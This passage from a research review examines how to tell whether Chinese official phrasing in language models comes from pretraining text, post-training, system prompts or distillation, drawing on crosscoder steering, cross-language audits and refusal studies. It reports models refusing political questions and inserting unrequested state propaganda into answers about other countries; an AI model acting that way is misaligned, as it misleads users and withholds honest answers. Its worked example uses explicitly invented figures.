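Another method lets researchers change the behaviour they find. Many concepts in a language model seem to correspond to directions in its activations, called features. A crosscoder is a separate, smaller network that learns a list of features from two models at once. It has to reconstruct both models' activations from a limited number of features at a time, which makes the features more likely to correspond to recognisable concepts.

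Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for features that one model has and another lacks. An ordinary crosscoder tends to find features that the models share, so they reserved part of their crosscoder's feature list for each model alone. They trained it on 100 million pairs of matching tokens from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

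One of the features reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese government's positions. Qwen refused to answer when the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square. It gave an answer resembling propaganda when they strengthened the feature by adding its direction to Qwen's activations, and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Across 30 prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 rated Qwen's answers as agreeing more with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives when the feature was strengthened and less when it was weakened. The answers remained coherent, and the same feature had almost no effect in Llama.

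The crosscoder also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the accusation that China traps poor countries in debt. Strengthening one of these could make Qwen bring up the official position in reply to an unrelated prompt. The broad feature appeared in all three runs, which used different random seeds, and the narrower ones appeared in two.

These experiments bear on whether refusals and official wording have the same cause. In Qwen3-8B, one feature affected both, so the two behaviours are at least connected inside the model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link in DeepSeek-R1-70B. That model's reasoning ended immediately in nearly all its refusals and in some longer answers that followed official positions.

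The experiment also shows that Qwen had learned something about Tiananmen that its answers normally left out, so missing facts in the corpus can't fully explain its refusal. But its ability to produce official language when the feature was strong could have come from either pretraining or post-training. Pretraining may have created a feature for the style and opinions of Chinese state media, and post-training may then have made it more active when a user asks about politics.

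Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the feature came from, and comparing a Chinese model with an American one could not have shown this. They searched the results for ideological features because earlier research had led them to expect some. Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The features reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism, so a national feature is not in itself a sign of unusual training.

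A similar pro-government feature appears in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but that model builds on Qwen's weights, so it is not an independent case.

The next step is to look for the feature in Qwen3-8B's base model. If it is there and responds to Chinese state media, pretraining created it. If it is also inactive when the base model answers ordinary questions about Tiananmen, but active when the chat model does, post-training made it active on those questions. The researchers report that, in preliminary tests, crosscoders had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. A simpler first test would be to add the feature's direction to the base model's activations and see whether official phrases become more common.

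### Base models that may already contain instructions

All these comparisons assume that a model released as a "base" has received no post-training. Companies increasingly blur this line by adding instruction data (questions with example answers) to the last part of pretraining, which can raise benchmark scores. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) started two runs from the same partly trained model and gave one of them 7% instruction data. The instruction data alone raised that run's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, by about seven percentage points.

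Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM 4's base model was trained on data of this kind. Its preferences among countries had a spread of 19.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 to 8.9 for the other six base models. Post-training reduced GLM's spread to 3.8 points but widened the spread in every other family. They couldn't verify their suspicion from what Zhipu AI has released, so they left GLM out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral.

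If they are right, the Chinese company behind GLM is unlikely to have added the extra data to promote the official line, because GLM's base model was the most hostile to China of all seven. The company may have used answers from a foreign chatbot, though this is only a guess. Something else in the corpus could also explain the score.

The case that DeepSeek added instruction data to its 7B base model is weaker. Bladon and Bent dropped the model because it tended to choose the same country whether they asked who had acted more justifiably or less justifiably. Its two sets of scores had a correlation of +0.91, when a real preference should produce a negative one. The test therefore didn't work on this model, but that isn't evidence of added instruction data. The faint signal that Haselhorst and colleagues found doesn't show it either.

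The compliance figures may contain a more general warning. Six of the seven base models gave at least 99% of their probability to the letters A and B, as one would expect from models that had seen many exam questions. Mistral's base model gave them almost none. The difference could come from how each model divides text into tokens, but it would be worth checking how much exam-style material the six had trained on.

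An investigator can look for signs of instruction data by giving the base model a prompt in the company's chat format. If the model answers smoothly and stops at the right place, it has probably seen that format before. If it produces gibberish, as Qwen3-1.7B's base model does, that is weaker evidence that it saw no instruction data, because a company can include questions and answers as plain text. Comparing versions of the model from several points in pretraining is a better method, but few developers release these versions. The Allen Institute does for its OLMo models.

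Comparing a base model with its chat version could seriously mislead an investigator about where an official phrase came from. Suppose a company added a few thousand approved answers about Taiwan during the last weeks of pretraining and then released the result as its base model. The base and chat versions might use "sacred territory" equally often, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the phrase had come from the web.

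## What the language and topic of the prompt reveal

An investigator without access to a model's weights can still ask the same question in another language, or about another country, and see whether the official phrases appear or disappear. Researchers who compared languages have drawn opposite conclusions. Waight and colleagues found that American models' answers are more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and attribute this to the training corpus. Ko found more official wording from some Chinese models in English than in Chinese, and suspects that their developers trained them to produce it. Both arguments depend on how much a developer's later training differs between languages, which outsiders rarely know.

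### The same question in Chinese and English

When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government, especially in simplified Chinese. Among the other languages they tested, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too, but less. This gave the researchers reason to expect that commercial models, if trained on similar text, would also favour China more when asked in Chinese.

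The researchers first tested this on GPT-3.5. They asked it questions about political leaders, institutions and systems in both languages, then translated every answer into the other language. This let nine research assistants compare two answers in the same language, without knowing which was originally in Chinese, and choose the one that reflected more positively on its subject. They chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, but only 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on 191 questions about other countries. Translation alone therefore does not seem to make an answer sound more positive.

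They then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of 828 questions about six countries. All four models they tested gave more favourable answers about China when asked in Chinese.

| Model | Comparisons in which the Chinese answer was more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear gap between languages. For several of the models, answers about Russia and North Korea were more favorable in Chinese, in between 53.5% and 77.8% of comparisons. This supports the corpus explanation well, because Chinese state media often defend authoritarian governments friendly to China, and it is hard to see why OpenAI or Anthropic would want a model to be kinder to North Korea in Chinese.

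The gap also appeared with questions real people had asked. The researchers took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again described the subjects of these prompts more favourably in Chinese.

None of these audits counted official phrases either, so they are better evidence of the source of a model's favourable attitude than of its phrases.

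### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 other countries. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language, because most text in such a language should come from one media system. They asked about 134 questions per country, in its own language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

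The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when prompted in the national language compared with English. For the freest countries, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, while the GPT models tended to be slightly more critical in the national language.

The countries with the least press freedom include Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, whose languages are scarce online. A model that writes Turkmen badly might fall back on bland praise for any government. To check this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. If bland praise were the cause, answers about those two countries should also have been more favourable in the languages of less free countries. That link mostly disappeared, although models did favour China somewhat more in those languages. The main pattern also held when the researchers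 replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

This is still a correlation across 37 countries, and press freedom may be correlated with how much post-training a company does in each language. Post-training can also hide a gap. For example, the differences were much smaller for questions about named leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians. A small gap therefore doesn't show that state media had little influence on the corpus.

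### A Chinese model with a small gap

The researchers have repeated the Chinese–English comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Model Audit*, a page on their companion website, reports that every model still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, reports that the relationship with press freedom also appears in newer models.

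A model can show signs of state influence without a large gap between its answers in different languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China won only 59% of comparisons with its English ones, because the English answers were already very favourable. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the phrase the party settled on in 2021.

The researchers therefore also compared different models in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit* treats each of the 18 combinations of model and language as a competitor and ranks them with a Bradley–Terry model. Each competitor *i* has a strength *β*ᵢ, and the odds that a judge finds *i* more favourable than *j* are exp(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ). V4 Pro ranked first on China in both languages. A judge would find it more favourable than an average competitor about 98% of the time, which is odds of about 40 to 1.

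V4 Pro's results are also incomplete. The researchers dropped the 22.5% of questions that it refused in at least one language, whereas the original study had kept refusals in. If V4 Pro tended to refuse the most sensitive questions, the language gap measured on the remaining ones may be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about as often, so high refusal rates are not limited to Chinese models.

A strong preference in both languages suggests that something other than Chinese web text is responsible. English web text contains plenty of criticism of China's political system, so a model that learned its English answers mainly from that text should reflect some of that criticism. Post-training is a good explanation, but another possibility is that DeepSeek used so much Chinese text in pretraining that the attitudes carried over into English, as they did to a lesser extent in Llama 2.

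### When later training also differs by language

Attributing a gap between a model's English and Chinese answers to its pretraining corpus assumes that post-training affects both languages about equally. This is probably false for American companies. If most of a company's post-training is in English, the model may learn to give balanced answers in English while its Chinese answers stay closer to the corpus. The experiment with Llama 2 is some evidence for this, because the effect of scripted news weakened when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese.

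Even if post-training was uneven, the favourable content would still have come from the corpus, and post-training would only have exposed it. The conclusion about American models therefore still holds, though the size of the gap reflects both pretraining and post-training.

The assumption is a bigger problem with Chinese models. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company would naturally write most of its political training examples in Chinese. That would make the model sound more official in Chinese than in English. A corpus full of state media would have the same effect, so finding this gap gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

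Russian models show that a company's controls can differ by language. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 156,486 answers in which 14 models described political figures in up to six languages. They divided refusals into three kinds. An error refusal is a message from the software instead of an answer. A canned refusal is a fixed text the model returns to many questions, and a generated refusal is one the model writes anew each time.

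GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, from the technology company Yandex, often gave canned refusals. For example, YandexGPT answered a question about Hunter Biden by saying that many websites had information on the topic and linking to a search page. Both models refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. Baidu's was the only other model to give canned refusals, and it rarely did.

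Noels and colleagues attribute canned refusals to a filter outside the model. That is plausible, but post-training can also teach a model a fixed refusal, as Naseh and colleagues showed with a small Qwen model. Identical wording is good evidence that the model isn't just repeating its pretraining text, but it doesn't show whether the refusal comes from a filter or from post-training. Noels and colleagues also didn't look for official phrases, so their study doesn't show whether the Russian models would call the war in Ukraine a "special military operation" when they do answer.

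Refusals can also vary by language for less political reasons. Mistral's model refused most often in Arabic, and a French company seems unlikely to have had a special policy for Arabic speakers.

### Language gaps without politics

Models also give different answers in different languages when no developer has an obvious interest in the result. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 American, Chinese and European models about 21 disputed inventions in 12 languages. When asked who invented the radio, the models mentioned Alexander Popov 85% of the time in Russian and 48% of the time in the other languages. Bi Sheng, the Chinese inventor of movable type, appeared in 98% of answers in Chinese and 79% in other languages.

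Across all the disputes, prompting a model in a claimant's national language raised the odds that it would name that person by about 80%, after adjusting for factors such as the length of the answer. Probably nobody trained a Chinese chatbot to promote Popov in Russian, so ordinary differences between the languages' training text are the best explanation, though Guey and colleagues did not prove this. The length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language, their rough measure of how much had been written about that person, explained very little of the effect.

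Popov's case is also political, because the Soviet Union promoted his claim and created an annual Radio Day. But Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to the invention of printing, also gained 11 percentage points in Korean, and the researchers found no official commemoration of him. A language gap therefore does not require a state campaign. Ordinary national pride should produce a gap in free countries too, so the link with press freedom matters more to Waight and colleagues' argument than the Chinese–English gap alone.

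Some evidence also suggests that the gap between Chinese and English exists before post-training. Bladon and Bent found no statistically significant difference between the effect of Chinese prompts on chat models and on their base models (p = 0.66). This is consistent with the gap coming from the training corpus but doesn't establish that it does.

### Taiwan questions in two languages

Ko argues from a gap in the opposite direction. He asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as who governs it and whether it is a country, in English and in traditional Chinese. An answer passed if it used no phrases from a list of party phrases, did not evade the question and acknowledged that Taiwan governs itself. The scores of the six Chinese models are below, with two American models for comparison.

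| Model | Passed in traditional Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |

Ko reasons that if Chinese web text were responsible, the Chinese models should have done worse in Chinese. Three of them did worse in English, which he takes as a sign that their developers tuned them to spread the party's message abroad. He admits this is speculative.

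The scores are too weak to support that claim. For Qwen 2.5 and Kimi the difference is a single question, and MiniMax's difference is in the opposite direction. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference reached statistical significance in Ko's test (p = 0.046), and that test uses an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none in English that it failed in Chinese. If both directions were equally likely, all four differences would go the same way one time in eight (p = 0.125).

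The choice of script offers a simpler explanation. People in Taiwan write in traditional characters, so a model asked in that script may draw on Taiwanese text. Huang and colleagues found that R1 produced much less propaganda in traditional Chinese than in simplified. Ko did not test simplified characters and lists this as a limitation. The missing comparison is a serious problem for his argument, because most of the party's text is in simplified Chinese.

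The pass rule is also a problem because, taken literally, it fails any answer that contains "One China principle", even one that attributes the principle to Beijing and then explains Taiwan's objections. This might explain some of the American models' lower scores in Chinese, because their failed answers often described the Chinese government's perspective.

Ko's quotations are more revealing than his scores. In its reasoning about Taiwan, R1 wrote that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". A newspaper article would normally just state the principle. The words "we must accurately convey" sound more like the effect of post-training or a system prompt, although party guidance for propaganda workers contains similar language and could have been in the corpus. Qwen3 Max returned error messages to several questions, including when Taiwan's National Day is, probably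 because of a filter on the service.

### Statements about China in answers about other countries

A question that doesn't mention China may be a better test, because ordinary text on its subject gives the model less reason to use Chinese official wording. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, describes an experiment of this kind. It tested DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 on the same 40 topics for 36 countries and Taiwan. The topics ranged from food and geography to elections, human rights and the war in Ukraine.

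Kimi was asked in English how Australia views the international order. After an opening sentence about Australia, it praised China's development under the Communist Party, mentioned the "community with a shared future for mankind" and added that "China is willing to work with Australia".

Claude scored every answer on a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0: the answer addresses the country, and any mention of China is relevant.
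- 1: it contains mild, unnecessary references to China.
- 2: content about China displaces a substantial part of the answer.
- 3: it barely addresses the country and resembles official Chinese rhetoric.

CEIAS counts a score of 2 or 3 as significant insertion. In the English run, 551 answers reached that level, just under a tenth of those about countries other than Taiwan. About 68% of the 551 were complete diversions. Answers about food, geography and education were mostly free of insertions, but Kimi diverted 69% of the time on questions about political opposition, and DeepSeek did so 19% of the time.

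The rates were much higher in Mandarin. On the ten most affected topics, the average rose from 24% to 59%, though the rate did not rise for every model.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

One question, about a country's policy on Taiwan, has a large effect on the lower English figures. Qwen inserted official content in its answers 86% of the time and GLM 42%. If that question is one of the ten, as its high rate implies, it accounts for more than half of each model's English average. It is also the hardest to score, because many governments endorse Beijing's position and an accurate answer about them would contain official Chinese wording.

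The diverted answers repeated a few phrases across models and countries. Besides the "community with a shared future", these phrases included "non-interference in internal affairs", "win-win cooperation" and the claim that a policy "suits its national conditions". CEIAS did not publish a count of these phrases. "Win-win cooperation" is weak evidence because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also used it.

### Why a model might change the subject to China

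If a model is only echoing its training text, its wording should depend on the subject of the question. Most English text about Australia's foreign policy comes from Australians and their allies, and little of it turns into praise of the Chinese Communist Party. Kimi can answer questions about Australian food, so it presumably understood which country the question was about. Something made official Chinese wording more likely when the topic was political.

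Post-training could lead a model to give officially approved answers to questions that aren't about China. A company that trained its model on approved answers about human rights and the international order would mostly use questions about China. The model might then connect the approved answers with those topics without learning that they applied only to China. The small Qwen model that Naseh and colleagues trained made a similar mistake. After learning to skip its reasoning on questions about Taiwan, it began to skip it on science questions too.

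CEIAS also reports that the diversions did not depend on a country's location, political system or relations with China. If the model had simply absorbed Chinese coverage of each country, one might expect different results for Pakistan and Estonia. The similar results across countries are consistent with a response that the model learned for a topic.

However, the corpus contains transcripts of Chinese Foreign Ministry press conferences, where journalists ask about other countries and the spokesperson replies with China's position. "China is willing to work with" is a standard phrase in these replies, whichever country follows. A model trained on many of these transcripts might learn to answer formal questions about foreign affairs in the same way. This is more plausible in Mandarin, where the transcripts make up a larger share of the relevant text. It is also more plausible for questions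 about foreign policy than for questions about the treatment of opposition parties in Mexico.

The third possibility is that the service around the model affected the answers. The experiment used OpenRouter, which passes each question to one of several providers, and a provider may add its own system prompt or run a modified version of the model. CEIAS notes that the same question did not always produce the same kind of answer through other routes. The developer's released weights alone may therefore not explain the diversions. Running those weights without a system prompt would settle this, but CEIAS did not do so.

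The experiment's main weakness is that it included no non-Chinese model. If an American model also switched to China's position when asked in Mandarin, the training corpus would be enough to explain the switch. Waight and colleagues questioned American models and found no general preference for Britain or the United States in either language, but they measured favourability and might not have noticed a shift towards China's position.

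The scoring has smaller problems. Claude judged the answers without a full check by blinded human readers, and CEIAS does not report translating the Mandarin answers to hide their language from the judge. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points, but they could explain a gap of a few points.

Each model also answered each question only once. The temperature was 0, so the models chose their most probable words, and repeating a question would probably have changed little. A greater concern is that the 36 versions of a question differed only in the country's name. They show convincingly that the country hardly matters, but Kimi's 69% on political opposition comes from a single wording. Showing that the topic triggers the response, rather than a particular word, would take several different questions per topic.

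### Taiwanese food

The results for Taiwan differed from those for the other places in the CEIAS experiment. Across all 40 topics, including the harmless ones, Qwen inserted official content in 97.5% of its answers about Taiwan, although it had the lowest rate in Mandarin on the ten sensitive topics. DeepSeek did so in 90% of its answers about Taiwan, Kimi in 87.5% and GLM in 50%.

Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the statement that "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" and then described the food as part of Chinese cuisine. Recipes and restaurant reviews rarely begin that way in any language. The word "national" may have prompted the correction, since it implies that Taiwan is a country, and people on the mainland object to that implication online. But Qwen makes the correction on almost every topic, which is hard to explain by the corpus alone. Qwen's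 answers appear to depend on the name of the place, whereas Kimi's depend more on the topic.

CEIAS cites a China Media Project investigation in which an earlier Qwen model, when asked about China, produced rules for itself such as keeping the answer positive. When asked about Kenya or Belgium, it produced rules to answer neutrally. Training or instructions specific to China would explain both this difference and why Qwen can discuss human rights in Mexico normally but not noodles in Taipei.

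### How much each pattern is worth

Nobody has measured how often these patterns appear in models whose training is fully known, so the strengths below are judgements and not calculated likelihood ratios.

| Pattern in the answers | Explanation it favours | Strength | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American model favours China more in Chinese than in English | Corpus | Fairly strong | Post-training in English accounts for part of the gap |
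| A Chinese model uses more official wording in Chinese than in English | None | Very weak | Corpus and post-training predict the same gap |
| A Chinese model uses official wording equally in both languages | Post-training | Moderate | Attitudes from Chinese text carry over into English |
| A model asked in English about another country recites China's position | Post-training or a system prompt | Moderate | The model imitates Foreign Ministry transcripts |
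| The same thing happens in Mandarin | Post-training or a system prompt | Weak | Such transcripts are more common in Chinese text |
| A model adds a sovereignty claim to answers about harmless subjects | Post-training or a system prompt | Fairly strong | The question implies that Taiwan is a country |
| A model gives one fixed text in reply to many different questions | A filter or post-training | Strong | A common stock phrase, if the text is short |

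The table has no row for inheritance because a student model can pick up any of these habits from its teacher. If Kimi and DeepSeek divert in the same way, the two companies may have responded to the same regulations, or one may have trained its model on answers from the other's. Asking the models more questions won't show which happened, so an investigator would have to test whether the models are related.

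Several patterns together can be more informative than any one of them. Suppose a Chinese model recites the official position on Taiwan in English, Korean and Farsi, does so in answers about food, and continues when someone runs its weights without a system prompt. Post-training would explain all of these results, while repetition of pretraining text would need a separate explanation for each. The model could still have learned the wording from the *People's Daily* during pretraining.

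## An audit that could separate the causes

No single test separates all the possible causes of an official phrase. But different tests leave different causes open, so an audit could combine them in five steps:

1. Fix a list of official phrases and matched control phrases before questioning the model. Researchers have built such lists, but apparently none with all the controls described below.
2. Compare how well the model completes each phrase with how often it uses the phrase unprompted. Researchers have run both tests, though mostly in separate studies.
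3. Compare the date of each phrase with the dates of the model's training text. Methods for dating the text exist, but applying them to official formulations is a proposal.
4. Repeat the tests on the base model and on suspected parent models. Researchers have done this for other behaviour.
5. Measure the audit's own errors on models with planted phrases. This is also a proposal.

### Building the phrase list

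The investigator should publish the list of phrases before seeing any answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to add phrases because the model produced them, which would make almost any model look suspicious.

A program can find candidate phrases by counting repeated runs of words. In *Slogans or Stance?*, Gong and Sun (2026) collected 80 speeches, nearly all by leaders of China's centrally run state companies. They split the text into words and kept every five-word run that occurred in at least 15% of the speeches (12 of 80), which produced 53 entries. "Cultivate world-class enterprises with global competitiveness" appeared in 44 speeches, and "realise the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" in 26.

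Anyone can repeat this procedure, but it finds repeated phrases whether or not they are officially approved. One entry, found in 36 speeches, is "report of the 19th Party Congress", which is the name of a document. Company speeches also contain many business slogans and probably little about Taiwan. An investigator should therefore extract phrases from several kinds of official text and have people check them against Wang's four marks of a formulation. For other countries, the state media articles that Li and colleagues collected could supply candidate phrases. The English articles are sorted by crawl date, so they also show roughly when a phrase became common.

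Each phrase under investigation then needs several kinds of companion.

| Kind of phrase | Example | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Current, sensitive subject | "Sacred territory", of Taiwan | The behaviour under investigation |
| Current, uncontroversial subject | "Rural revitalisation" | Whether the model has taken on official style in general |
| Retired | "Liberate Taiwan", which gave way to "peaceful reunification" in 1979 | Whether the model draws on old text |
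| Plain paraphrase | "Taiwan belongs to China" | Whether the model favours the wording or only the position |
| Non-political fixed phrase | A proverb that is equally common | How well the model knows any phrase of that frequency |

The control phrases are the hardest to get right. They should be as common as the official ones and have endings that are equally hard to guess. The two sets that Waight and colleagues compared differed greatly in both respects. The investigator can't count phrases in a company's private corpus, so it would be sensible to count them in two or three open ones and keep only the matches that hold in all of them. Website notices make poor controls because companies may strip them out of the training data.

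Wei and colleagues used a stricter version of the paraphrase control. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, randomly chose one from each pair to include in the training data, and checked whether the model gave it a higher probability than the other. An investigator can't randomise the party's choice of wording, but can test the official phrases and their paraphrases on a model trained on little state text, to see how much more probable the official version would be anyway.

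### Completion and unprompted use

Completing a phrase shows that a model has learned it, but not that the model tends to use it, so the investigator also needs prompts that don't contain the phrase.

The choice of measure can decide the result of a completion test. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, a 2026 study of planted text, found that whether a model appeared to have memorized the same items depended on the measure used. One of Wei and colleagues' models assigned measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in training, but exact completion showed an effect only at 16 copies. The investigator should therefore choose both the measure and the phrases in advance.

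A failed completion also doesn't rule out fine-tuning on the phrase. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on examples whose answers included a secret four-digit code. They then hid the code and measured its exposure:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(*r*)

Here *r* is the code's rank when the model orders all 10,000 possible codes by probability. Exposure is 13.29 if the right code comes first and 0 if it comes last. Median exposure reached the maximum after 16 repetitions when the questions in the training examples left out the code. When the questions included it, exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions, because the model had learned to copy the code from the question.

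Something similar could happen with official phrases. If a company's training questions mostly ask the model to explain a phrase, the model may learn to use it only after the user does. If the phrase appears only in the answers, the model has to learn when to use it. The comparison is imperfect because a random code is new to the model and a common slogan isn't.

Tests of unprompted use need a realistic mix of tasks. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared answers to ordinary requests with text on the web and found that the amount of copied wording varied a lot by task. Most audits of Chinese models ask direct questions, but only 30% of the Chinese political requests to ChatGPT in Waight and colleagues' sample sought information or opinions. Half asked for a piece of writing, and 18.4% asked for help with proofreading, translation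 or summaries.

Real documents can provide a benchmark. Juzek and Ward had a base and a post-trained version of Llama continue medical abstracts, then compared the continuations with each other and with the abstracts' real second halves. Of the 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its output than in the real text. An investigator could do the same with news reports about Taiwan from several countries. A model that only reflects its corpus should use "sacred territory" about as often as the journalists did.

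### Dating the phrases

Xi Jinping introduced "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), a term for growth driven by advanced technology, in September 2023. If a model whose pretraining text ended before then uses the phrase, it must have picked it up later, through fine-tuning, a newer teacher model, continued pretraining, or a web search if the investigator left search on. For example, Meta's pretraining data for Llama 2 ended in September 2022, so a model built on Llama 2 must have got the phrase in one of these ways.

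The model should also be able to define the phrase, because parts of it are older. The 2022 Party Congress report used the phrase's first two characters, 新质, to describe new kinds of combat forces.

For most models, the investigator has to estimate when the training text ends. An early method, *Dated Data* (2024), looked for the month after which a model found news articles harder to predict. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, use verb tense instead. They give a base model the words "In 1990 there", "In 1991 there" and so on, and find the first year for which

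P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

Across 13 base models, this year differed from the end of the training data by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.71 years for the earlier method.

Asking the model for the date is much less reliable. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied learned which year to state from fine-tuning. A system prompt changed the stated year 94.6% of the time but the year implied by verb tense only 1.7% of the time.

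In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) developed a test that uses only a model's answers. They ask 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, and look for dates after which accuracy suddenly falls. Many models have two such dates. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was less accurate for events after February 2023, and less accurate again for events after January 2025, perhaps because its developer had added a smaller amount of newer text.

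These results limit what the phrase "new quality productive forces" can show about DeepSeek. Accuracy fell in September 2023 and July 2024 for a March 2025 version of V3, and only in July 2024 for a May 2025 version of R1. The training data for both models therefore probably included text written after the phrase was introduced, so both models could have learned the phrase in pretraining.

Both methods also mainly date English text. One relies on verb tense, which Chinese verbs don't have, and Pęzik and colleagues took the questions for the other from British and American news sites. A Chinese company's Chinese text could easily be newer than its English text.

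An investigator could test the model on phrases from known dates. For each half-year, the test would include several new official phrases and several non-political Chinese phrases that became common at the same time, such as film titles and product names. If the model knows official phrases from 2024 but non-political ones only up to mid-2023, its later training data must have contained a lot of official language, whether from state news, example answers or a teacher model.

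Retired phrases work in the opposite direction, since a model that volunteers "liberate Taiwan" is probably drawing on old text in its corpus.

### What each cause predicts

The last step is to repeat the tests on the base model and on any suspected parent models. The table assumes that the phrase is common on the web and that the base model was not trained on hidden instruction data.

| Test | Corpus echo | Installed through the corpus | Installed in post-training | Inherited by distillation |
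|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's completion | As good as for matched phrases | Better than for matched phrases | Same as echo | Same as echo |
| Base model's unprompted use | About as often as in real documents | More often | Same as echo | Same as echo |
| Change in use after post-training | Small | Small | Large rise | Large rise |
| Retired phrases | Completes them and sometimes uses them | Depends on the texts chosen | Completes them but rarely uses them | Depends on the teacher |
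| Phrases newer than the pretraining text | Doesn't know them | Doesn't know them | May know the official ones | May know whatever the teacher knew |
| Lineage test | No parent | No parent | No parent | Identifies the teacher |

An echo and a phrase installed through the corpus differ only in degree, so telling them apart depends on how good the matched phrases are. Post-training and distillation can look the same in every row except the last, and a lineage test can miss a teacher that isn't among the candidates. The table leaves out inheritance through weights because a fine-tuned model would repeat its parent's results.

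The result in the post-training row also depends on the base model. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that followed instructions, refused requests and performed tasks about equally well. After identical further training, they diverged depending on the data used at the end of their pretraining. A large rise in official phrases after post-training could therefore partly reflect late pretraining data that had no visible effect on the base model.

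### One phrase with invented numbers

Suppose a Chinese company releases a base model and a chat model, and an investigator tests both for the phrase "sacred territory". All the figures below are invented.

| Measurement | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Completes sentences containing "sacred territory" | 81% | 83% |
| Completes matched non-political phrases | 79% | 80% |
| Uses "sacred territory" in answers about Taiwan | 4% | 45% |
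| States China's claim in plain words only | 10% | 15% |
| Uses "rural revitalisation" in answers about the countryside | 20% | 22% |

The base model predicts the official phrase about as well as other phrases of the same frequency, which gives no reason to think that the company filled its corpus with official text.

Post-training changed the model's position, raising the share of answers that supported China's claim from 14% to 60%. It also seems to have changed the wording. In the base model, 29% of supportive answers (4 of every 14) contained "sacred territory". If post-training had taught only the position, the phrase should have appeared in about 17% of the chat model's answers (29% of 60%), but it appeared in 45%.

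The best explanation is that something in post-training favoured the wording on Taiwan in particular. The chat model is less likely to have taken on official style in general, because "rural revitalisation" hardly became more common.

Distillation could still explain that result. If a lineage test on five likely teacher models finds no match, an installed formulation becomes the better explanation, though the company might have used a sixth teacher. The numbers also can't distinguish a phrase that someone at the company wrote into example answers from one that raters happened to prefer.

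### Measuring the audit's errors

Without a known error rate, the verdict in this example is only a reasoned judgement. Researchers could measure the rate by planting phrases in models whose training data is fully public:

1. Invent fixed phrases for imaginary political matters, each with a plain paraphrase.
2. Assign each phrase at random to general pretraining, the end of pretraining, fine-tuning answers, a teacher's outputs or nowhere, and change the assignments from model to model so that every phrase is planted at every stage.
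3. Train the models and check that the planting worked.
4. Give independent auditors the models and the phrases, but not the assignments.
5. Count how often the auditors name the right stage.

Some phrases should go into both pretraining and post-training, since "sacred territory" may well have entered R1 through both. The open Olmo 3 models would be a good starting point because, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), their makers released versions from several stages of pretraining and post-training. One complication is that the later pretraining data already includes instructions and reasoning examples.

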